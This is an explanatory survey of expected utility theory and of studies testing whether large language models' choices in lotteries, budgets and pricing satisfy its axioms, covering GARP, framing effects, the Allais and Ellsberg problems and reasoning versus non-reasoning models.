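# Expected Utility Violations by Large Language Models in Pricing, Negotiation and Arbitration

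## What expected utility theory requires, and how it is tested on a language model

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of what makes choices under uncertainty coherent. It applies whenever someone must pick an option before knowing how it will turn out, such as when setting a price, deciding whether to settle a lawsuit or ordering stock. According to the theory, a coherent chooser behaves as if they assign a number to every possible outcome, weight each number by the outcome's probability and take the option with the highest total. The theory does not prescribe what anyone should want. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, when they derived this rule from a short list of conditions on preferences, called the axioms.

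Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. People now let these models make decisions that involve money, so it is natural to check whether the models' choices are consistent with one another. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) was an early, broad test. It turned principles of economic rationality into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer, and put them to 14 models. The strongest was GPT-4 Turbo, which has long since been superseded. Later studies mostly examine the pattern of a model's own choices instead of scoring them against correct answers, and their results depend heavily on the model.

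The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An 80 per cent chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200. Expected utility is the same sum, with each payoff replaced by how much it is worth to the chooser. The theory allows risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value.

### The four axioms

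The axioms govern preferences among lotteries. A lottery here is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and a sure sum counts as a lottery with one outcome. Write A ≽ B when the chooser finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B when the two are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In that notation the axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out, are these:

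| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The chooser can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Whoever finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
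| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred | If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p |

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models, works from the same four.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But if "preferring" an option just means picking it, and the chooser has to pick, completeness holds automatically. Many tests on language models require a reply of "A" or "B", so they cannot detect violations of completeness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds two further replies, one for equal preference and one for "depends / cannot decide".

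Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that many people who say at first that they would never risk their lives for £10 would still cross a road to pick up a £10 note. Independence rests on the idea that a component shared by two lotteries cannot be a reason to favour one over the other. In the expected utility formula, the shared term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

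Stefánsson also lists the reduction of compound lotteries as a condition, which other presentations treat as a technicality. It requires that a prize won by tossing three heads in a row be worth the same as a one-in-eight chance of winning that prize in a single draw. Enjoying or disliking the act of gambling therefore cannot affect a lottery's value.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome x a number such that

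A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) = Σ p(x) · u(x).

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem also gives a way to measure it. With u($0) = 0 and u($4,000) = 1, we can offer someone a choice between $3,000 for sure and a chance p of $4,000 and otherwise nothing, then raise p until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.87, then u($3,000) = 0.87. Someone whose utility was proportional to money would be indifferent at p = 0.75, so this person is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

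The theorem shows that coherent preferences can be *represented* as maximising expected utility, whether or not the chooser calculates anything or would recognise the numbers involved. Researchers can therefore test a language model using only its choices, without a theory of what happens inside it.

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the theory from lotteries, which have known probabilities, to choices where the probabilities are not given, such as those that depend on next month's demand for a product. His options are acts, whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is actual. Savage showed that if preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a utility function u and a unique probability function P, and the chooser ranks each act f by U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summing over the states s. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between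 two acts should not depend on any state in which they have the same outcome. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which people violate this principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies that black is more probable than red.

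### Risk aversion and the Allais example

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a compact version, the common-ratio example, people choose first between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. A risk-averse chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff would pick the $3,000 option both times.

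| Option | Expected value | Expected utility, u(x) = √x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | 54.8 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 50.6 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 13.7 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 12.6 |

Both times, this chooser takes the $3,000 option although the $4,000 gamble has the higher expected value. These choices are cautious but coherent, because one utility function explains both.

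People tend to do something else. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put the two questions to respondents in 1979, 80 per cent took the sure 3,000 and 65 per cent then took the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of them must have switched. No utility function permits the switch. With u(0) = 0, taking the sure sum requires

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000),

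and taking the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiply that second inequality by four and it becomes 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), the exact opposite. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, show where the axiom comes in. Each lottery in the second question is a mixture: a 25 per cent chance of the corresponding option from the first question and a 75 per cent chance of nothing. Independence says that mixing in the same 75 per cent chance of nothing cannot reverse the ranking.

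Whether the switch is irrational is disputed. Savage gave the inconsistent answers to a version of Allais's problem, decided he had made a mistake, and revised his answers. Some philosophers hold that the switch is reasonable, because missing a guaranteed gain hurts in a way that missing a chance of one does not. Others keep the axiom and redescribe the outcome as "nothing, plus disappointment", which removes the contradiction.

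The violation may also be small. Using published estimates of how people distort probabilities, Chambers and Echenique calculate that raising the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 to 27 per cent would make the two rankings consistent. They prove more generally that preferences that nearly satisfy the axiom are close to some expected utility function. The size of a reported violation therefore matters, as well as whether it occurred.

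Expected utility theory also rules out some kinds of caution. Suppose someone refuses, at every level of wealth, a coin toss in which they would either lose $100 or win $105. The economist Matthew Rabin showed, as Stefánsson recounts, that an expected utility maximiser who does this must also refuse a coin toss in which they would either lose $2,000 or win any amount, however large. So someone who always refuses the small bet but accepts the large one for a large enough prize is not maximising the expected utility of wealth.

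### Money pumps and Dutch books

The classic defence of transitivity is that breaking it can cost money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells of a newly appointed professor in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on the desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, each time for more prestige at slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because the pay gap is now large. Starting with contract A, the professor

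1. pays $20 to exchange A for C,
2. pays $20 to exchange C for B,
3. pays $20 to exchange B for A.

The professor judged each trade an improvement but ended up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean could start again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the chooser but together producing a sure loss.

A professor who knew the whole scheme in advance could escape it by working backwards from the last offer and stopping after the first exchange. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first proposes that the professor pay a small fee to keep A and end the matter. If the professor declines, the dean offers B for A, and if that is refused, C for A. A far-sighted professor would expect to accept the last offer, preferring C to A. The middle offer is then a choice between B and C, and the professor prefers B. That makes the opening proposal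 a choice between B and A less a small fee, so the professor pays the fee, even though refusing every offer would have kept A for free. It is disputed whether incoherent preferences must cost anyone money outside such contrived sequences.

Inconsistent probabilities can also be exploited. A Dutch book is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a product sells out at 60 per cent and the chance that it does not at 50 per cent. The forecaster should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the product sells out, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one pays out, so the forecaster loses 10 cents either way. If the stated probabilities added up to less than one, an opponent could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets from the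 forecaster instead.

### Obtaining a choice from a model

A test on a language model begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. One very simple prompt in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presents two options labelled A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only the letter. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses a more detailed prompt for a two-player game, which lists what each player earns under every combination of moves and asks for a single choice.

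The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to them, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. For a token i with score zᵢ the probability is

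P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can often adjust. Suppose that only "A" and "B" have any real chance and that the score for "A" is higher by one. At T = 1 the model answers "A" 73 per cent of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 raises that to 88 per cent, and doubling it to 2 brings it down to 62. At zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. Temperature therefore changes how often the less likely letter appears but not which letter is likelier, and a test run only at zero cannot distinguish a 51 per cent leaning from a 99 per cent one.

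Researchers can measure a model's leaning in two ways. The first is to read the probability of its choice directly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this by labelling the options "1" and "2", so that the first token contains the whole choice and no replies need to be sampled. Experiments on people can only estimate that probability from repeated trials. The second way is to ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation so that no answer influences the next. Foster collects 480 replies per decision problem from models run on local hardware, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and 120 from commercial models, where the margin is about nine. With only forty replies, a model that picks an option 52 per cent of the time will pick it in fewer than half of them in about a third of experiments, and a few such results can look like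 an intransitive cycle.

Reading off the first token works only when the answer comes first. A conversational model answers without a trained phase of written reasoning, but a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and its final letter depends on those steps. Researchers then have to let the model finish and extract the choice from the end; Foster asks for a closing sentence in a fixed form. They also lose some control over sampling, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offer no temperature setting (*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, 2026). Even a fixed temperature does not guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that the provider may process the request alongside different ones or change the model version, and either can slightly shift the probabilities from which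 tokens are drawn.

These tests measure how often a model picks each option, whereas the axioms are about preferences. The simplest way to connect the two is to say that a model prefers whatever it picks more than half the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the token scores themselves as utilities with a random element added, so the probabilities also indicate how strong a preference is. Because this interpretation is an assumption, the paper tests whether the resulting choices satisfy the axioms.

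### Why invariance comes first

Expected utility theory also requires invariance, which means that a choice must stay the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes. This requirement is not among the four axioms but is built into the notation. Preferences are defined over lotteries, and a lottery is just a set of outcomes with their probabilities, so u must assign the same value to any two descriptions of the same lottery. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), observed that theorists assume invariance tacitly and do not state it as a testable axiom.

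People readily violate expected utility theory. In one experiment, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Eighteen per cent favoured radiation when the statistics were given as the number of patients who survive, and 44 per cent did when the same statistics were given as the number who die. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the change in wording. In a second experiment, respondents faced two decisions together, and 73 per cent combined a sure gain of $240 with a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Only 3 per cent chose another combination that was better by $10 in every eventuality. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the figures for respondents, nobody picked the worse combination.

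The issue is more basic for a language model because its input is the wording itself. Two phrasings of the same gamble are different strings of tokens, and the softmax formula does not require the model's choice probabilities to be the same for both. In the symmetric-prize version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 31B, when writing out its reasoning, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies in one role. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the pooled replies split evenly between the actions and looked like random choice.

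A model that always picks the first option will appear to violate transitivity if it is tested with the pairs "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A". It picks A, then B, then C, which forms a cycle even though the choices reflect only the order of the options. Reversing the order within each pair would reverse the cycle. A transitivity result therefore means little until the researcher has varied the order and the labels.

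The opposite error is to distinguish outcomes too finely. If "contract A" and "contract A, when another was on offer" count as different outcomes, any inconsistency can be explained away. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule prevents that, but it requires a prior judgement about what a chooser may reasonably care about.

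### Incoherence, bad arithmetic and missing goals

An axiom violation is a set of choices that no single utility function can explain. A purchasing agent commits one if it chooses supplier X's offer over Y's, Y's over Z's and Z's over X's while all the terms stay fixed. Each choice would be unobjectionable alone, but no assumption about the agent's aims can explain all three.

A calculation error is a choice that serves a stated goal badly because the chooser miscalculated. Suppose a shop asks a model to maximise expected revenue per visitor, and 70 per cent of visitors would buy at $10 and 60 per cent at $12. Expected revenue is $7.00 at $10 and $7.20 at $12. A model that multiplies 12 by 0.6, writes down 6.20 and recommends $10 has made a calculation error. The recommendation is wrong because the shop asked for the highest expected revenue, but it does not break an axiom, since a seller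 with square-root utility would also choose $10 for a single visitor. Raman and colleagues similarly treat computing an expectation and respecting transitivity as separate skills that maximising utility draws on.

Some instructions do not specify what the model should maximise. If a user only asks a model to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, there is no basis for calling either answer a mistake. Foster's game prompts similarly describe earnings without telling the model to maximise them. Users cannot count on a model to point out that the goal is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* reports that neither of two models abstained on any of 60 comparisons that the stated preferences left undecided.

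Observed choices do not always reveal which of these has happened. Arithmetic errors across several decisions can produce choices that no utility function fits. A missing goal can do the same if the model avoids risk in one conversation and picks the higher average payoff in the next. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the prompt, first stating the goal and then adding the expected values. If the model's switch between the two Allais questions disappears once the prompt says "maximise the expected payoff", that suggests a missing goal. If the switch disappears only when the prompt also lists the four expected values, that suggests arithmetic errors.

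## Dividing a budget: GPT-3.5 and the consistency of its purchases

Economists can check purchases for axiom violations without knowing what the buyer wants. They compare what the buyer chose with what else the money would have bought. In 2023 four economists ran this check on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people did, but its score fell sharply when the economists worded the prices differently.

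### What purchases reveal

Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend on each of two visits to a shop that sells goods A and B. The two prices swap between the visits.

| Prices | Cost of 2 A and 4 B | Cost of 4 A and 2 B | The buyer takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A $1, B $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 A and 4 B |
| A $2, B $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 A and 2 B |

On each visit the buyer could have bought the other basket and had $2 left to buy more of both goods. If the buyer always wants more, the first visit shows that the buyer prefers the basket of 2 A and 4 B, and the second shows the opposite. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

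The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends the idea to chains of purchases. If a buyer chose basket 1 when they could afford basket 2, and basket 2 when they could afford basket 3, then basket 1 is treated as at least as good as basket 3. To satisfy GARP, the buyer must never choose basket 3 when basket 1 costs less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each purchase t, it must be possible to find a number uₜ, the utility of the basket, and a positive number λₜ, the worth of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

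uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · (cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t − cost of basket t at those prices).

In the shop example, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When a solution exists, many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, so passing the test does not show which one describes the buyer's preferences.

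Few real buyers are perfectly consistent, so researchers also measure how inconsistent their choices are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index does this by multiplying every budget by the same factor before checking what else the buyer could have afforded. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. In the example it is 0.8, because a buyer with $8 would have no money left after buying the rejected basket. An index of 0.8 means that the buyer may be wasting as much as 20 per cent of the budget. A trader who could buy each basket for $8 at one visit's prices and sell it to this buyer for $10 at the other visit's prices would keep the $2 difference.

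The index can equal 1 despite a GARP violation if a rejected basket would have cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods at stated exchange rates. The goods differed across four domains:

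- risk: two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances;
- time: money today and money in a month;
- social: a payment to the decision maker and a payment to a stranger;
- food: meat and tomatoes.

Each run consisted of 25 tasks with randomly generated prices. The economists collected 100 runs per domain at temperature 0, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the original tasks or to one of two reworded versions.

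| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | Mean index, GPT-3.5 | Mean index, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Random choice would almost never pass the test, since 99.9 per cent of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. But a buyer who ignores prices and always spends half the money on each good satisfies GARP perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. It did so more reliably than people, with average rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people.

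The half-and-half buyer would also pass this check. The utility function that the economists fitted to GPT-3.5's choices is better evidence that it was doing something else. In the risk task, the fitted values imply that when one asset costs half as much as the other, GPT-3.5 puts about two-thirds of its points into the cheaper one.

### The same budgets in different words

The original tasks gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". For the first variation, Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the budgets. GPT-3.5's average index dropped in every domain. In the social task it fell to 0.698, with 88 per cent of runs below 0.9, and the model now tended to give more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. In the second variation, the model chose from 11 preset divisions of the points, and its average index again fell in all four domains. People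 also became less consistent under both changes, at least in the risk and time tasks, but their consistency fell less than GPT-3.5's.

Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 barely changed the index, although up to a tenth of the replies then contained no valid answer. Describing the decision maker as old or young, male or female, or more or less educated made no difference.

The drop after the rewording is a failure of invariance, since only the description of the budgets changed. The low scores also show that choices within the reworded condition violated the axioms. The cause is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for the reworded prices and "all or nothing" for the list of options. An even split cannot be the whole explanation, because a buyer who always spends equal amounts on the two goods, or always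 buys equal quantities of them, satisfies GARP. The contradictions must involve replies that departed from such a rule.

Bad arithmetic could also explain the inconsistency. With "Y points = 1 unit", the buyer has to divide to find out what the points will buy, whereas the original wording required multiplication. A model with steady preferences would also look inconsistent if it divided wrongly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show that any single purchase was a mistake, because the model's only instruction was to choose what it liked.

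### Later models and other domains

Two of the four economists returned to the risk and social tasks with new colleagues in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four models have since been overtaken, but the results show how quickly one of the earlier weaknesses disappeared in larger models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged at least 0.994 in both tasks, and replacing the free answer with a list of 21 options did not significantly change their scores. The small models did worse with the list. In the risk task, Llama's score fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902.

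The layout of the conversation also affected consistency. In the standard version, the model made one decision at a time and could see all its earlier answers, which may help it stay consistent. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 tasks into one prompt, Qwen's index in the risk task fell to 0.739 and Llama's in the social task to 0.756. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 0.99.

The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wang and colleagues tested various demographic descriptions and occupations and found no significant effect on the index in any of the four models. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave models specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, in similar tasks. According to Andrews, this substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

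Consistency is also less common on moral questions. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, put five questions to 39 models, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 possible sets of answers, and the limits on those sets changed between rounds, as prices do in a shop. Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of this consistency is real. The test is harsh, because the 100 options may omit the one a consistent model would have picked. Ability does not explain which models passed, since the seven included both a GPT-4 model and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

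Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that results in this literature vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain, and therefore recommends using them to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function. For example, GPT-3.5's index in the social task was 0.997 under one wording of the prices and 0.698 under another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which reads portfolio choices from token probabilities, likewise distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to irrelevant features.

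### Training on consistent buyers

Afriat's theorem can also be used to produce training data. Any record that satisfies GARP could have come from someone maximising a utility function, so a researcher can generate such records without choosing a utility function first. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, did this to improve Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series and is not a language model. Their program

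1. drew prices for three goods and a random division of the budget among them,
2. kept the resulting basket only if adding it to the buyer's record caused no GARP violation, and drew again if it did,
3. repeated this until the buyer had made 50 purchases.

They generated 50,000 artificial buyers this way, trained a small set of added parameters on 40,000 of them and used the rest for validation. They then tested the model on 154 real people from an earlier portfolio experiment. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and had it predict the later choices from the new prices.

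The training reduced the average distance between predicted and actual baskets by 31 per cent for the next choice, from 20.53 to 14.09, and by 17 to 18 per cent over the next five, ten or fifteen choices. The predictions improved on average even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves, but over ten choices they got worse for 33 people.

Aguiar and Kashaev compare the trained model with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses that respect the budget, but not with a version trained on artificial buyers who choose inconsistently within the budget. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how budgets and prices work rather than from consistency itself. The study also concerns predicting other people's purchases, so it leaves open whether similar training would make a language model's own choices more coherent. Andrews proposes a more direct approach, penalising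 a model for incoherent answers during training.

### What a consistent buyer can still get wrong

GARP tests whether purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function over baskets, a weaker requirement than expected utility. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally likely states and two assets, each paying out in a different state. The assets cost $1 and $2, and the buyer takes one unit of the cheap asset and two of the expensive one for $5. Two units of the cheap asset and one of the expensive one would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for $4. The buyer has wasted a dollar, but the purchase passes GARP because the test only detects inconsistencies between purchases.

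A buyer can also satisfy GARP and break independence. Take someone who values a fair coin toss at 40 per cent of the better prize plus 60 per cent of the worse one. This rule is a utility function over pairs of payoffs, so the person's purchases in the risk task would always satisfy GARP. By the same rule

- a toss for $0 or $100 is worth $40,
- a toss for $0 or $40 is worth $16,
- a toss for $40 or $100 is worth $64.

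Now suppose this person faces a coin toss between $16 and $64. Under independence, replacing each prize with an equally good gamble must leave the value unchanged. The result is a 25 per cent chance of $0, a 50 per cent chance of $40 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. That is the same as an even chance of getting either $40 or the toss between $0 and $100. Both are worth $40 to this person, so the toss between $16 and $64 should also be worth $40, but the person's rule values it at $35.20.

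Chen and colleagues fitted a rule of this type to the risk task. Expected utility requires a weight of 0.5 on the better outcome. They estimated 0.508 for GPT-3.5 and 0.618 for people, so GPT-3.5 was close to expected utility on average. But they assumed a particular family of utility functions and left out runs with an index below 0.95, so the estimate is not a test of independence.

Dembo and colleagues had students divide a budget among three assets 50 times and calculated the efficiency index under increasingly strict assumptions. The index exceeded 0.95 for 63.1 per cent of the students when any increasing utility function was allowed. The share fell to 28.0 per cent when the function also had to rule out waste of the kind in the two-asset example, and to 16.1 per cent when it had to take the expected utility form. Most of the students' departures from expected utility therefore came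 from inconsistencies more basic than a failure of independence.

The third asset makes the test more informative because a buyer's choices can form a longer cycle, as the professor's did with the contracts, even when no two purchases directly contradict each other. This can't happen with only two goods, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, where every GARP violation includes such a contradictory pair. In August 2026 Andrews knew of no study that had tested a language model's budget choices against Savage's version of expected utility.

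## Choosing between lotteries: tests of the four axioms

A budget experiment can show that a buyer is inconsistent without showing which axiom the buyer violates. Choices between two lotteries can test one axiom at a time, because a researcher can build the second question from the first so that a single axiom links the answers. The earliest such tests on language models reused the examples that Allais and Ellsberg had devised for people.

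### Allais and Ellsberg put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a 2023 workshop paper, gave the Allais problem to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The model violated the independence axiom, but in the opposite direction to people. People tend to take more risk once neither option is certain, whereas the model took less.

GPT-4 did better on the same problem. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, used a version in which both options share a prize z:

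- Option A gives a 66 per cent chance of z, a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Option B gives a 66 per cent chance of z and a 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

Independence implies that z should not affect the choice. When z was zero, 83 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose A. When z was $2,400, which turns B into a sure $2,400, only 18 per cent did. GPT-4 chose A both times. It wrote out the expected values of A and B ($825 and $816 when z was zero, $2,409 and $2,400 when z was $2,400) and chose the option with the larger one. It also chose the $4,000 gamble in both halves of the common-ratio example. Maximising expected value is the same as maximising expected utility with u(x) = x, so these answers satisfy independence.

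GPT-4 did worse on the Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered $100 on red or $100 on yellow, it chose red. Offered $100 on "red or black" or on "yellow or black", it chose "yellow or black". Most people answer the same way, but if both answers are strict preferences, the first implies that red is more probable than yellow and the second implies the opposite.

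In its explanation, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote that "yellow or black" offered a higher chance of winning because the number of winning balls is always 60. "Red or black" could have anywhere from 30 to 90 winning balls, so its chance of winning could be lower or higher. When the researchers added a general principle of consistent choice to the prompt, GPT-4 answered consistently.

The two answers alone would not prove a violation, because someone who thinks red and yellow equally likely is indifferent in both questions and may break the ties either way. GPT-4's remark about a higher chance is the evidence that it did not regard the options as tied. A sharper test would pay $101 on the options with unknown odds and $100 on the others, so that no set of probabilities could justify choosing the known odds twice.

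Other models of that period resembled people more closely. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models six questions about preferences, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answers, which violate expected utility theory, to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. One question offers the same final sums twice, first as gains on top of $1,000 and then as losses from $2,000. People mostly take the sure sum in the first version and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count only taking the sure sum both times as rational, which is stricter than expected utility theory, since a risk-seeking expected utility maximiser would gamble both times.

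### Four axioms as four questionnaires

*Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) tests each axiom separately. It covers open-weight models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 models and Olmo 3 7B. Researchers can switch Qwen3's written reasoning on or off, and Olmo 3 comes in versions with reasoning (Think) and without it (Instruct). The models could reply "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

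| Axiom | Example | What counts as a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | No clear comparison, or a different choice when the order changes |
| Transitivity | Three moral options compared in pairs: a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, a silence that costs a life | A cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a p per cent chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p going from 0 to 100 in steps of five | More than one switch between the options |
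| Independence | A 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases | A ranking that differs from the one before the $10 was mixed in |

Across families and sizes, models complied with the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they often failed even these simple tests, so the researchers restricted their later analysis of preferences to reasoning models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar divide between reasoning and conversational models, though Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found typically human patterns in reasoning models too.

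The questionnaires do not always measure the axiom they are named after. A model whose choice changes with the order of the options violates invariance, but it may still be able to rank them. A model that switches back and forth as the chance p of the better prize rises can still satisfy continuity, which requires only that *some* p make the options equally good. It violates the rule, which follows from independence, that a higher chance of the better prize is an improvement.

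The tests also differ in difficulty. A program that answered "A" or "B" by tossing a coin would pass the completeness and independence tests half the time and the transitivity test three-quarters of the time, but it would almost never switch only once across the 21 continuity questions. The independence example is also easy because its first lottery is better for anyone who prefers $30 to $20, so it lacks the tempting guaranteed sum that makes Allais's problem hard.

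In the continuity and independence tests, the model's stated goal was to maximise its monetary gain. With that goal, it should switch at p = 50, where both options are worth $20 on average, and any further switch is a calculation error. The completeness and transitivity prompts did not always include a goal. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and answered "Indifferent". This answer breaks no axiom, because it fits a utility function that gives every sum the same value, but it would be useless to a user who wanted the larger amount.

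### Risk, ambiguity and a prompt to feel fear

The researchers next estimated how Qwen3-4B values gambles. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with an expected value up to 15 per cent higher or lower. With reasoning enabled, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum, even though the prompt stated no goal.

They also fitted a function that replaces each stated probability p with a decision weight,

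w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

When α and β both equal 1, w(p) = p, as expected utility theory requires. People usually overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which is one explanation of the Allais pattern. Qwen3-4B's weights were close to linear in probability, and its utility was nearly proportional to money.

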